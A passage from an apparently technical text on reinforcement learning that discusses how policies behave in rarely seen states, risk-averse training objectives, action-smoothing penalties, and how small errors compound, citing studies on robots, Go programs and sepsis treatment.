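Unlike a policy stored as a table, a neural network outputs an action even for states it has never met, because all states share the same parameters. Suppose the server policy from earlier has learned from backlogs of up to 500 requests that it should hold, since such backlogs clear within minutes. When 5,000 requests are waiting and half the servers are restarting, the network extends the function it fitted to the small backlogs. The resulting action may be sensible, but there is hardly any data to check it against.

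How well a network extrapolates depends partly on how its inputs describe the state. In *Mini-Batch Risk-Averse Deep Q-Learning*, Patel and Ruszczyński (2026) trained a simulated underwater robot to collect data at some points on a grid and transmit it from others. One network received the full map, and another received ten summary features, such as the distance to the nearest collection point. The full-map network had the lower training loss, but on 300 new maps it earned a mean reward of 236 and finished the task on 95 percent of them, while the summary-feature network earned 260 and finished on all of them. Rotating a map changes the full-map input but not the problem, so the full-map network had to learn from data what the distance features provided automatically.

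As the server policy improves, it generates less of some of the most useful training data. Early in training, it often causes long backlogs and learns something about clearing them. Suppose these backlogs take up 1 percent of time steps at first and 1 in 100,000 later. If the algorithm trains on the latest million steps, the number of relevant samples falls from 10,000 to ten. Updates from ordinary states meanwhile keep changing the shared parameters, so the policy may lose what it learned about clearing long backlogs. In a queue with no upper limit, training can never cover every backlog length, because a backlog can always exceed the longest one in training.

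### Taking over from another policy

Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, tested whether trained policies could cope with recoverable states they had not reached themselves. In their *relay evaluation*, one policy controls a simulated robot for a while, then a second, independently trained policy takes over. They compare this to a self-driving system taking control from a human mid-drive.

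The researchers trained 160 policies, ten for each combination of four algorithms and four walking tasks. The algorithms were SAC, TD3, PPO and a version of PPO made robust to disturbed observations. They ran each policy for 200 episodes and drew five states from each of the 100 episodes with the highest returns. The other policies for the same robot then started from those states. A policy failed if the simulator ended the run early, typically because the robot had fallen.

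The table shows average failure rates in percent. Each range covers the four algorithms that could have produced the starting states. The second column shows how often the policies that produced these states failed when started from them.

| Robot | Original policy | SAC | TD3 | PPO | Hardened PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 0.1–3.9 | 34–84 | 61–96 | 78–93 | 63–77 |
| Two-legged walker | 0.0–0.8 | 15–27 | 25–37 | 70–87 | 75–89 |
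| One-legged hopper | 0.0–0.9 | 24–33 | 20–44 | 57–70 | 37–44 |
| Four-legged ant | 0.6–1.3 | 2–3 | 8–10 | 3–4 | 3–4 |

The low rates in the second column show that the states were recoverable. The ant did well throughout, probably because four legs make it hard to tip over. Policies trained with the same algorithm also differed widely. SAC humanoids that took over from other SAC humanoids failed 38 percent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 34 percentage points.

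Lan and colleagues saw that each humanoid policy balanced by holding the upper body in its own fixed posture. A policy that took over from another had to move the robot from the previous policy's posture to its own without falling. A two-dimensional map of the states that six humanoid policies visited showed almost no overlap, even between policies trained with the same algorithm. Making policies robust to disturbed observations helped the humanoid and the hopper somewhat but not the walker. This robustness prepares a policy for small changes around familiar states, but another policy's posture may be far from all of them.

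The team then changed SAC's training so that some episodes began in states the policy had visited earlier in training. The method chose the state with the lowest value estimate from five candidates, since low estimates tended to go with failure. With the same three million steps of experience, the failure rate of SAC humanoids fell from 38 to 6 percent on other SAC policies' states and from 84 to 25 percent on the hardened PPO policies' states. Choosing old states at random lowered the 38 percent rate only to 20 percent. The return in ordinary episodes did not fall with the value-based method.

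When episodes started in states from one other policy, the humanoid's failure rate rose to 56 percent, which Lan and colleagues attribute to overfitting. With states from eight policies, the rate fell to 11 percent, but adding states from eight more brought no further improvement. Even the larger set did not cover all the ways a humanoid can run.

These experiments are stronger evidence than most that unfamiliar states lead to wrong actions, because they showed that another policy could continue from the same states. They do not show how often a policy would enter such states on its own. In ordinary tests, the PPO humanoids failed only about 4 percent of the time.

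### Go positions that self-play rarely produces

An opponent can look for unfamiliar states on purpose. KataGo, an open-source Go program that plays far better than any human, learned mainly from games against itself, so positions that neither side would aim for are rare in its training data. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat a fixed version of KataGo (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2023). The second program won more than 97 percent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it did not play Go well in general.

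In the best-known version of the attack, KataGo forms a large ring of connected stones, and the attacker gradually surrounds it. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save the stones. The attack also worked against other superhuman programs without further training, and human experts learned to carry it out without computer help. The weakness is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one training run.

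*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested three defences: training on hand-built positions of the dangerous kind, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different network architecture. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the ring. Adding samples from a rare region therefore corrected play in some of its positions but not all. An ordinary environment does not search for a policy's weaknesses as these attackers do, so their win rates are weak evidence of how often such positions would arise by chance.

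### Rare treatments for sepsis

A policy that learns from past records can also lack data in a common state if it recommends an action that people seldom took there. The best-documented example concerns sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Doctors often treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The AI Clinician, a research system from 2018, recommends doses of both.

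Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020), in *Trajectory Inspection*, rebuilt the AI Clinician from the records of 20,090 intensive care admissions. The system sorts patients' conditions into 750 states and combinations of doses into 25 actions, and makes one decision every four hours. The reward is +100 if the patient survives for 90 days and −100 otherwise. In each state, the policy picks the action with the highest estimated value. It excludes actions with fewer than five examples in that state, but does not otherwise adjust for the number of patients used to make each estimate.

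In one state, which appeared 632 times in the training data, clinicians most often gave 30 millilitres of fluid and no vasopressor. They did this 161 times, and 13 of the patients died. The policy recommended 848 millilitres and a vasopressor, a combination clinicians had given six times. All six patients survived, but if both treatments had a 92 percent survival rate, that would still happen 60 percent of the time. The result is also compatible, at the 95 percent level, with a true survival rate as low as 61 percent. One patient in this state was recovering well from heart surgery, and doctors had already withdrawn most or all of these drugs.

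A policy that picks the action with the highest estimated value is likely to pick one whose estimate is high by chance. Suppose a state has ten rarely used treatments, each given to six patients and each with a true survival rate of 85 percent. There is a 99 percent chance that all six patients survive on at least one of them. That treatment will look better than a common one whose 90 percent survival rate is based on hundreds of patients.

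Ji and colleagues found the same pattern more widely. In the 100 states where clinicians had most rarely taken the recommended action, that action appeared in the data an average of 6.4 times per state, compared with 154.5 times for the clinicians' usual action. Clinicians usually gave no vasopressor in 99 of these states, but the policy recommended one in 87 and a large dose in 49. Together, these states held 26.2 percent of the transitions in the training data, so counting visits to each state would not have revealed that the recommended actions were rare there.

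Before this study appeared, the AI Clinician's developers had answered a critique by Jeter and colleagues. Their reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019), reported that clinicians had taken the recommended action more than 5 percent of the time in 513 of the 750 states. The developers concluded that the system does not suggest decisions that doctors almost never make. But in the other 237 states, clinicians had taken the recommended action 5 percent of the time or less, and those states could include all 100 that Ji and colleagues examined.

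Komorowski and colleagues also defended their model of how patients respond to treatment by comparing 2.5 million simulated patient histories with the records. Mortality was 22.47 percent in the simulation and 22.5 percent in the records, and the average length was 14.51 steps and 14.42 steps, respectively. Ji and colleagues observed that the distributions differed even though the averages matched, with too many short stays in the simulation. They traced this partly to data preparation, which cut off long stays after 20 steps and recorded them as finished. The model also learned to simulate discharges of patients who were still receiving vasopressors. These made up 52.8 percent of the simulated stays that ended in discharge and survival, against 4.9 percent of such stays in the training data.

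Jeter and colleagues had also objected to the four-hour interval between decisions. The developers agreed that it was "quite coarse" and called it a compromise between the available data and the need to model sudden changes. They stressed that the system was far from ready to set patients' doses. They also dismissed the critics' comparison of a patient's real and recommended doses, because it came from a different model and covered only one case.

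Learned policies may also change the dose too abruptly. Jia, Burden and colleagues (2020) note in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* that some learned policies set the vasopressor dose from the patient's current state alone. Clinicians change it gradually because a sudden large change can harm the patient.

Recommendations of rare treatments are also hard to evaluate. The developers estimated the AI Clinician's value from past records using *importance sampling*, which gives weight to the parts of a patient's history where the doctors' decisions agreed with the policy's. A policy that recommends rare treatments agrees with few histories, so both the recommendation and its estimated value are based on few patients. These studies used only past records, so they do not show that the AI Clinician harmed anyone.

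### Training that gives bad outcomes more weight

If the ordinary average gives rare failures too little weight, developers can, for example, maximise the return's conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average return over the worst fraction p of episodes. With p = 5 percent, each of those episodes counts 20 times as much as in an ordinary average, and the other 95 percent do not count. The policy then learns little from its successes, which tends to slow training.

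To avoid this, Zeng and Dixit (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, maximise the mean return while requiring the CVaR to stay above a limit that moves with the policy's performance. In the basic form of their method, an episode with return D counts as

D − (λ/p) × max(η − D, 0).

The threshold η tracks the return that separates the worst fraction p of episodes from the rest. The multiplier λ grows while the CVaR is below its limit. Ordinary episodes therefore still guide the policy, and bad ones carry an extra penalty that increases with how far their return falls below η.

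Zeng and Dixit trained four-legged robots on flat ground and tested them in eight altered simulations. When the simulation added drifting errors to the velocity readings or a delay to the joint commands, the policy with p = 5 percent achieved nearly twice the mean return and CVaR of ordinary PPO. PPO did best in two other simulations, one with a slope and one with altered joint control. On a real robot, the success rate on a ramp was 30 percent for PPO, 55 percent with p = 5 percent and 70 percent with p = 25 percent. On artificial grass with hidden obstacles, the rates were 55, 85 and 60 percent, in the same order. With 15 trials per case, each rate has a standard error of roughly 10 to 13 percentage points. More weight on bad outcomes does not always help, since the most cautious policy sometimes failed by not climbing the ramp.

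Patel and Ruszczyński apply caution at each step instead of to whole episodes. Ordinary Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, averages over the possible next states. Their method draws N next states from the same situation and uses the worst of them. For N = 2, the expected result is the mean future cost plus half the average absolute difference between two independent draws. If the worst outcome has probability q, its weight rises from q to 1 − (1 − q)^N, or about Nq when q is small. With N = 2, a worst outcome that occurs once in 100,000 steps counts about twice as much as in ordinary Q-learning.

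The underwater robot was tested on 300 new maps, with and without random destruction, which training had not explicitly simulated. With a 10 percent probability of destruction, the N = 2 policy's mean reward was 35.8 percent higher than the ordinary policy's. Its upper semideviation, the average amount by which losses exceed their mean, was 8.6 percent lower. Without destruction, its mean reward was about 4 percent lower. The method needs two independent next states for the same state and action. A simulator can supply both, but a live service cannot repeat the same moment to get the second.

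Other methods apply the generalized Pareto distribution from the previous section during training. Somayaji NS, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory*, start from policies that estimate the whole distribution of future returns for each state and action. The usual estimate of a quantile at level τ from n samples has a variance of about

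τ(1 − τ) / (n f²),

where f is the probability density at that quantile. Far into the tail f is very small, so the estimate is noisy. Their method, EVAC, replaces the worst 4 percent of the distribution with a fitted Pareto tail and then optimises CVaR.

In one test, a simulated robot had a 5 percent chance of a penalty at each step it ran above a speed limit. EVAC policies exceeded the limit in 2.87 percent of steps, compared with 16.55 to 41.3 percent for three other risk-averse methods, and earned almost as much reward as the best of them. In the two-legged walker task, EVAC also had the fewest violations, but it earned only 173 points, while the highest-scoring alternative earned 588.

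A penalty with a 5 percent probability is far more common than the rare failures that concern most operators. EVAC trained for 100,000 steps on these robots. A policy that spent half of those steps above the speed limit would receive about 2,500 penalties. If the penalty probability were 1 in 100,000, it would probably receive none. Somayaji NS and colleagues fit the Pareto tail to samples from the policy's own estimated distribution. The fit can smooth a noisy estimate, but it cannot add a kind of loss missing from that estimate.

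Gao and colleagues use a similar fit to keep costs below a limit. Standard methods require only the mean cost to stay below it. Their method, EVO, adds a safety margin to the mean, calculated from a Pareto fit to the costs above the mean, and replays extreme samples more often. They report that in simulated navigation tasks, EVO soon brought costs below the limit and had no further violations during training. However, the published curves show costs averaged over six training runs, so individual episodes may still have exceeded the limit.

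In the comparisons with other methods, EVO fitted the tail to 20 samples, and on one task it still kept costs below the limit with only 10. Even with 20 samples, if the shape ξ is 0.5, its standard error is about 0.34 by the formula from the previous section, which leaves the far tail almost undetermined. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that extreme costs become rarer as training progresses, so there are fewer of them to fit as the policy improves. They add samples from earlier versions of the policy, multiplying each old cost by the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one. Without these samples, the fit became too sensitive to individual values. But multiplying by this ratio is designed for estimating averages and can distort the shape of a tail.

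CVaR objectives and fitted tails both depend on the bad episodes that training has produced. If the ten samples from a rare region all come from one visit, giving them 100 times as much weight makes the policy fit that visit more closely but adds no information about what would have happened after a different action. Starting new episodes in difficult states, as Lan and colleagues did, supplies the missing experience, but it requires a simulator that can restart from a saved state and a way to choose which states to save.

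## Why a fixed policy switches back and forth, and what smoothing changes

A policy can pick a reasonable action at every step and still waste effort by reversing it at the next. A policy with fixed parameters may do this because two actions are nearly tied, its output changes steeply with its input, it draws actions at random, or it has no memory of what it already tried. Researchers have developed penalties, mostly for robots, that make a policy's actions smoother. Few experiments test whether smoother actions also lead to fewer large losses.

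### Nearly tied actions

Take a policy that picks whichever of two actions has the higher estimated value. The true values differ by the action gap Δ. Each estimate has an independent Gaussian error with standard deviation σ, and both errors take new values at every step because the observation changes. The difference between the two estimates then has a standard deviation of σ√2, so the worse action wins with probability

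p = Φ(−Δ / (σ√2)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below x. The action changes if the worse action wins at exactly one of two successive steps, which has probability 2p(1 − p). With σ = 0.2, a gap of 0.1 gives a switch rate of 46 percent, and a gap of 1 gives 0.04 percent.

Real errors change less from step to step, because successive observations are similar. If the two actions are exactly tied and the difference between their errors has a step-to-step correlation of ρ, the switch rate is arccos(ρ)/π. This is 50 percent for ρ = 0, 14 percent for ρ = 0.9 and 4.5 percent for ρ = 0.99.

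Switching between near-ties loses little if the gap reflects all the consequences of each action, because each wrong choice then loses exactly its gap relative to the best policy, by the identity from the previous section. With σ = 0.2, the average loss pΔ is 0.036 per step when Δ = 0.1, and it never exceeds 0.05 for any gap. Large losses require something more, such as observations that lack the information needed to predict the loss from switching. In the server example, removing a server just before it finishes starting wastes the whole start-up, so the true gap between removing and holding is large. A policy that cannot observe which servers are still starting has to average over situations with and without a server about to finish, and the two actions may look nearly tied.

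One remedy is to have the policy switch only when the estimate for the other action is higher by more than a set margin. With Δ = 0.1, σ = 0.2 and a margin of 0.6, the switch rate falls from 46 percent to about 1 percent. But if conditions change and the other action becomes better by 0.5, the policy takes nearly three steps on average to switch, compared with about one without the margin.

### Shorter intervals between decisions

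Deciding more often makes near-ties more common. Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, proved this for environments that change continuously, building on an informal argument by Baird from 1994. If the policy holds each action for a time δt, the value of action a in state s is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) δt + γ^δt V(s′), with s′ ≈ s + F(s, a) δt.

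Here r is the rate of reward, V(s′) is the value of the next state, and F is the speed and direction in which the action moves the state. The action affects only the terms r δt and F δt. Both shrink in proportion to δt, so the gap between action values does too, and as δt approaches zero every action has the same value. An action that lasts a hundredth of a second hardly matters, because the policy can correct it right away.

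The estimation error may not shrink with the gap. Suppose the server policy decides once a minute with a gap of 0.6 and σ = 0.2. By the formula above, it switches in 3.3 percent of steps, or twice an hour. If it decides every ten seconds with the same σ, the gap is 0.1 and it switches 166 times an hour. At one decision per second, it switches about 1,800 times an hour. Correlated errors would lower the last two figures, but faster decisions could still make a steady policy switch constantly.

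Baird's solution was to learn the differences between actions separately, on their own scale. Tallec and colleagues adapted it to neural networks by writing

Q(s, a) = V(s) + δt × A(s, a),

with A equal to zero for the action that the policy prefers. One network learns V and another learns A, which does not vanish as δt shrinks. They report that standard deep Q-learning and DDPG, a forerunner of TD3, collapsed at small time steps, while their version performed similarly over a wide range of steps. A related approach, in *Increasing the Action Gap* (2015), changes the learning rule so that it lowers the estimated values of inferior actions but leaves the best policies the same. A wider gap in the estimates makes it harder for a given error to reverse their order.

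### A steep map from observation to action

Many robot policies output a quantity, such as a joint torque, instead of choosing from a list. A tiny change in the observation may still cause a large change in the output, even though there is no second-best action to flip to. In *Stabilizing the Q-Gradient Field for Policy Smoothness in Actor-Critic Methods*, Lee, Kwak and colleagues (2026) trace this to how such policies learn. In actor-critic methods, one network, the critic, estimates Q(s, a), and another, the actor, learns to output the action the critic rates highest.

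At the highest-rated action a*, the slope of Q with respect to the action is zero. If the state changes slightly, the slope changes too, and a* has to move until the slope is zero again. For a single state variable and a single action, this gives

da*/ds = −Q_sa / Q_aa,

where Q_sa is how fast the slope changes with the state and Q_aa is the curvature of Q in the action. With several variables, if the size of the first is at most M and the peak curves downward by at least μ in every direction, the action changes by at most M/μ per unit of change in the state. For example, with Q_sa = 2 and Q_aa = −2, an observation error of 0.01 moves the action by 0.01. With Q_aa = −0.1, the peak is much flatter and the same error moves the action by 0.2. A flat peak is the continuous version of a small action gap, because many different actions have nearly the same value.

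The bound requires a peak that curves downward in every direction, and trained critics often lack one. In five of the six simulated tasks that Lee and colleagues used, ordinary TD3 critics met this condition in only 14 to 47 percent of cases. The bound is therefore better as a guide to what makes a policy steep than as a guarantee. Lee and colleagues also found that, between 9 and 36 percent of the time in those five tasks, the direction in which the critic pushed the action changed by more than 90 degrees from one step to the next.

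A steep policy can oscillate even without noise. In *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020) built a task in which the policy observes its distance s from a target and chooses an amount a to move. The best policy is a = s. The trained policies instead came close to using only two actions, a large move in one direction or the other. If a policy always moves one unit toward the target and starts 0.3 units short, it overshoots by 0.7, moves back to 0.3 short, and repeats this indefinitely.

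### Random choices between two good plans

Some policies draw each action at random, with probabilities that depend on the observation. Suppose a robot is driving toward a post and can pass it equally well on the left or the right. The action probabilities have two peaks, or modes. If the policy draws left with probability q, independently at each step, its switch rate is 2q(1 − q), or 50 percent when q is one half. Taking the average action instead would be worse, because it would steer the robot straight at the post.

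Suppose also that each step moves the robot 1 centimetre sideways, and that once it is 5 centimetres to one side, the policy always continues on that side. A robot that sticks to its first choice reaches that distance in 5 steps. With independent draws, it takes 25 steps on average, and in about 6 percent of runs the robot still hasn't reached it on either side after 60 steps. If the post is 60 steps away, the robot hits it in those runs, even though every action belonged to a good plan.

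Many robot policies now output an *action chunk*, a short sequence of actions that the robot carries out before the policy chooses again. In this example, if each chunk is five steps in one direction, one chunk is enough. With three-step chunks, the robot is only 3 centimetres to one side when the policy draws again, and half the time the next chunk brings it back to the middle, so it needs four chunks on average. Each reversal is also an abrupt change of direction at the boundary between two chunks. Longer chunks make these changes rarer, but the robot cannot respond to anything new until the chunk ends. Another option is to give the policy its previous chunk as an input so that it can continue the same plan.

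### Repeating forever without memory

Removing the randomness can cause a different problem. If the environment is deterministic, and the policy is deterministic and uses only the current state, each state has exactly one successor:

s_(t+1) = f(s_t, π(s_t)).

If the state at step 50 is identical to the state at step 40, then step 51 repeats step 41, and the policy goes through the same ten steps forever. The overshooting policy above repeats every two steps. In an environment with N possible states, any run of N steps visits some state twice, so a run that has not ended by then never will. The whole state has to repeat, not just the observation. A queue may hold 500 requests at both 9:00 and 9:10, but if different numbers of servers are starting up at those times, what happens next can differ.

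A cycle adds the same cost each round until something outside it, usually a time limit, ends the episode. The total costs of runs that enter a cycle therefore tend to form a second cluster, and the time limit determines where that cluster lies.

When a policy observes the full state, a cycle that reduces return means the policy has learned a wrong action in at least one state, since the best policy for a fully observed environment needs no memory. With incomplete observations, even the best deterministic policy without memory may cycle. Suppose a robot is looking for a tool in one of two rooms off a hallway, and its observation in the hallway doesn't show which room it has searched. Under a deterministic policy without memory, it always enters the same room, so it never finds the tool if the tool is in the other one. A robot with memory needs at most two visits. A robot that picks a room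 at random each time needs two visits on average, and more than ten in about one run in 1,000. It escapes the loop because each choice is drawn independently, which is also what delayed the robot at the post.

Noise in the environment can also break a cycle. If the policy escapes with the same probability ε on each round, it stays in the cycle for more than n rounds with probability (1 − ε)^n, which is an exponential tail. If ε instead varies between episodes, uniformly between 0 and 1, that probability averaged over episodes is 1/(n + 1). This is a power law with α = 1, so without a time limit the mean number of rounds is infinite. Cycles that are almost inescapable in some episodes and easy to leave in others can therefore produce a heavy tail in the strict sense. This conclusion rests only on the calculation and would have to be checked in any particular trained policy.

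### Penalties on changes in action

Most methods for smoothing a policy descend from CAPS (Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness), which Mysore and colleagues introduced. Instead of maximising the usual objective J alone, the policy maximises

J − λ_T ‖π(s_t) − π(s_(t+1))‖ − λ_S ‖π(s_t) − π(s̃_t)‖.

The first penalty, the *temporal* term, is the change in action from one step to the next. The second, the *spatial* term, is the difference between the actions in the current state and in a nearby state s̃_t drawn at random. The weights λ_T and λ_S set their strengths. The temporal term discourages oscillation directly, and the spatial term makes the policy less sensitive to noise in its observations.

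Mysore and colleagues tested CAPS with four algorithms on four simulated tasks, training 11 policies for each combination. They scored smoothness by how much high-frequency movement the actions contained, a measure that later studies also use. CAPS lowered the average score in all 16 combinations, meaning the actions were smoother. Mean returns rose for the four-legged ant with all four algorithms. On the pendulum swing-up task, they fell with three of the four because the smoother policies took longer to reach the goal. On a real quadrotor drone, CAPS cut power consumption by almost 80 percent compared with an earlier learned controller, whose oscillating signals could overheat the motors.

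A penalty on every change in action may also suppress useful changes. *L2C2* (2022) pointed out that the temporal term links each action to the next along the whole run, which pulls the policy toward one constant action, and that too strong a penalty may prevent it from learning the best policy. *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) therefore looks at changes in the rate of change. Kwak and Hwang (2026), in *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States*, adopt its penalty for their method, ASAP:

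‖(a_(t+1) − 2a_t + a_(t−1)) / (tanh(a_(t+1) − a_(t−1)) + ε)‖²,

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Compare the action sequences 0, 1, 2 and 0, 1, 0. The CAPS temporal term is the same for both, since each step changes the action by 1. In the ASAP penalty, the steady rise has a numerator of zero and costs nothing. The reversal has a numerator of −2 and a denominator of only ε, so its penalty is enormous. This comes closer to separating thrashing from purposeful change. ASAP also has a spatial term, which keeps each action close to a prediction made from the previous state.

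Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, go back to the simple temporal term and drop the spatial one. In their method, CATS, the policy minimises

ordinary loss + (k/K) × λ × the average of ‖μ(s_t) − μ(s_(t+1))‖²,

where μ is the policy's mean action, k is the number of training steps so far and K is the total. The penalty starts at zero and grows in a straight line, so the policy can first learn to do the task and then to do it smoothly. For the simulated ant trained with SAC, applying the full penalty from the start lowered the mean return from 3,656 to 2,572, whereas the gradual version raised it to 4,251.

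CATS can also reduce sensitivity to noise without a spatial term. If two states often lead to the same next state, the penalty pulls both actions toward the action in that next state, and so toward each other. Ahn and colleagues prove that the average squared difference between the actions in two such states is at most twice the temporal penalty. The effect depends on neighbouring states having similar successors, which they do not have when a small difference in position decides whether a robot falls.

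Kobayashi and Yamanaka (2026), in *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing*, address a problem with averaging. L2C2 penalises differences between the actions in neighbouring states, but it averages the penalty over each batch of data, so the steepest places count no more than the rest. Their new version combines the penalties x_1, …, x_N in a batch as

T × ln(e^(x_1/T) + … + e^(x_N/T)),

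with T set to the batch average. For example, if 99 penalties equal 1 and one equals 10, the large one determines 97 percent of the direction of the update, compared with 1 percent if each point had equal weight. The redesigned method also changes how L2C2 weights neighbouring states and measures the difference between action probabilities. In tests with two algorithms on three tasks, it made actions smoother in all six combinations and improved returns in five. In a separate test on the ant, where the goal is speed, returns fell as the penalty grew.

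### Smoothing the critic instead

Lee and colleagues argue that a penalty on the actor treats a symptom. If the critic's slope keeps changing direction, the actor has to compromise between following it and staying smooth. Their method, PAVE, leaves the actor's training unchanged and adds three penalties to the critic's. The first two limit how much the critic's slope changes when noise is added to the state and between successive states. The third keeps the critic's peak curved. It is necessary because a flat critic would satisfy the first two, and a flat peak makes the best action extremely sensitive to small changes in the state. The two-legged walker's mean return fell from 4,834 to 4,648 with only the first two penalties, but rose to 5,563 with all three.

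PAVE also reduced reversals in the direction of the critic's push, from 25 to 2 percent of steps for the pendulum and from 9 to 1 percent for the walker, but only from 36 to 33 percent for the ant. These results support the view that the critic's shape is one cause of oscillation, though not necessarily the only one, since penalties on the actor alone also produce smooth policies.

The table compares each method with the same algorithm without smoothing. It gives only the percentage change in the smoothness score, because scores from different tasks are not comparable.

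| Method | Algorithm | Task | Mean return without smoothing | Mean return with smoothing | Reduction in smoothness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAPS | TD3 | Pendulum | −153 | −173 | 87% |
| CAPS | PPO | Ant | 3,735 | 4,257 | 74% |
| ASAP | PPO | Hopper | 2,902 | 2,691 | 90% |
| ASAP | PPO | Walker | 2,654 | 3,128 | 80% |
| PAVE | TD3 | Hopper | 3,056 | 3,305 | 65% |
| PAVE | TD3 | Walker | 4,834 | 5,563 | 36% |
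| CATS | PPO | Hopper | 2,658 | 3,002 | 81% |
| CATS | PPO | Walker | 3,510 | 4,071 | 76% |

The differences between methods are less certain than the effect of smoothing. ASAP, which did well with PPO and SAC in its own study, did badly on a simulated moon landing when Lee and colleagues combined it with TD3. The mean return fell from 228 to 168, and the actions became slightly less smooth. Ahn and colleagues tuned CATS for their comparison but took the settings for four of its five competitors from the ASAP study, and this difference may have favoured CATS.

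### Fewer equipment switches in a simulated building

In a building, frequent switching has an obvious cost, because heating and cooling equipment uses extra energy to start and wears out sooner. Ahmed, Dixit and Brusey (2025), in *Higher-Order Action Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies to control temperature settings and air dampers in a simulated two-zone system, with dynamics fitted to data from a building. They put the penalty in the reward and gave the policy its last three actions as part of the state, which supplies some of the memory that a purely reactive policy lacks. Their preferred penalty is

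λ ‖a_t − 3a_(t−1) + 3a_(t−2) − a_(t−3)‖²,

the squared third difference of the actions. They report that it reduced equipment switching by 60 percent. They do not give the number of switches, and their argument that this saves energy rests on earlier work on equipment that turns on and off too often.

Ahmed and colleagues also compared penalties on the first, second and third differences in four standard control tasks, and concluded that the third gives the best trade-off. They gave all three the same weight, λ = 0.1, but equal weights do not make the penalties equally strong. For actions that alternate between 0 and 1, the squared first difference is 1, the second is 4 and the third is 16. They also measured smoothness by the spread of the third difference, which is what the third penalty reduces. With the third-difference penalty, the mean reward fell by about 30 percent in two of the tasks,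 from 1,052 to 725 for the half-cheetah and from 1,977 to 1,379 for the hopper.

### Whether smoother actions mean fewer large losses

Smoothing could make the tail lighter if oscillation causes the large losses. The best evidence comes from real robots. Ahn and colleagues trained a robot arm in simulation to move to a target and stay within 10 centimetres of it for one second. In simulation, ordinary PPO, CAPS and CATS all succeeded every time. On the real arm, with 36 targets, PPO succeeded 8 percent of the time, CAPS 50 percent and CATS 72 percent. The PPO arm kept swinging past the target. In a second task, which only required putting down a cube, the success rates in ten trials were 40, 60 and 50 percent, too close to tell the methods apart. Smoothing thus made a common failure less frequent in a task that required holding still, but these results don't show whether it prevents rare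 failures.

Kobayashi and Yamanaka tested a case closer to a rare event by sending a four-legged robot abrupt commands to change direction, with twice the usual sideways speed and no pauses. The robot fell with the ordinary policy but stayed upright with the smoothed one. This was a video demonstration, so it shows that smoothing can prevent such a fall but not how often it does.

Simulations with noisy observations suggest the same thing. With the strongest noise Ahn and colleagues tried, the hopper's mean return fell by 58 percent with ordinary SAC and by 39 percent with CATS. Like most results in this literature, these are means, so they don't measure the tail.

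Smoothing did not consistently change the spread of returns in the studies that report it. Lee and colleagues tested CAPS with TD3 over five training runs. For the hopper, the mean return rose from 3,056 to 3,609 and the standard deviation fell from 888 to 33. For the walker, the mean rose slightly, from 4,834 to 4,913, but the standard deviation rose from 423 to 1,383. Four runs with a return of 5,530 and one with 2,440 would produce almost exactly the walker's mean and standard deviation under CAPS. When a simulated arm had to lift a cube, ASAP barely changed the mean return, from 136 to 134, but more than doubled its standard deviation, from 15 to 32. Kwak and Hwang, who ran this test, suggest that suppressing oscillation limited exploration, so some training runs never learned the task properly. Much of this spread may come from differences between training runs, so it is weak evidence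 about the tail of any one fixed policy.

Smoothing can also delay a correction that the policy needs to make quickly. Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second and can brake at 8 metres per second squared. If it brakes fully at once, it stops in 25 metres. If a smoothed policy increases the braking steadily over one second, the car needs almost 35 metres. With an obstacle 30 metres ahead, the car that brakes fully at once stops with 5 metres to spare, while the car with the smoothed policy hits the obstacle at about 31 kilometres per hour. In ordinary driving, smoothing would make the car more comfortable and reduce wear, and if emergencies are rare, a short test would probably show only these benefits. In a milder case, Kwak and Hwang attribute ASAP's lower return on the hopper to excessive smoothing where the robot had to change its actions rapidly.

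In principle, a policy could learn to act smoothly most of the time and abruptly in emergencies, where the benefit of a quick correction would outweigh the smoothness penalty. But if training includes too few emergencies, the policy will probably change its actions gradually in them too, as it learned to do in ordinary states. Giving extra weight to the penalty where the policy is steepest, as Kobayashi and Yamanaka do, may remove dangerous overreactions, but it may also weaken emergency responses, since the penalty is the same whether or not a sharp change is useful.

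Smoothing also does not prevent some kinds of thrashing. CATS penalises changes in the mean action, and its smoothness scores exclude random draws, so they do not measure the switching that occurs when a policy samples between two plans. A policy can also follow a long cycle while changing its actions very smoothly, like the server policy that adds a machine every minute for an hour and then removes them all one by one. Researchers could test whether smoothing makes the tail lighter by starting smoothed and unsmoothed policies from the same difficult states, including some that require an abrupt response, and comparing their failure rates and CVaR.

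## How small errors and badly timed switches grow into large losses

A wrong action or a needless reversal often causes little loss at the step where it happens. The total loss depends on how the closed loop responds. The system may return to normal within a few steps, or the deviation may grow with each step until something stops it.

### One mistake leads to others

In *imitation learning*, a policy learns to copy an expert from recordings of the expert at work. The simplest form, *behaviour cloning*, treats each recorded step as a separate example of which action to take given an observation. Suppose the policy picks a wrong action with probability ε per step in the states the expert visits. Its first mistake may lead to a state the expert never visited, where the policy has no training data and is likely to make more mistakes. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for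 Imitation Learning* that the bound on the policy's extra loss relative to the expert therefore grows with the square of the length of the run.

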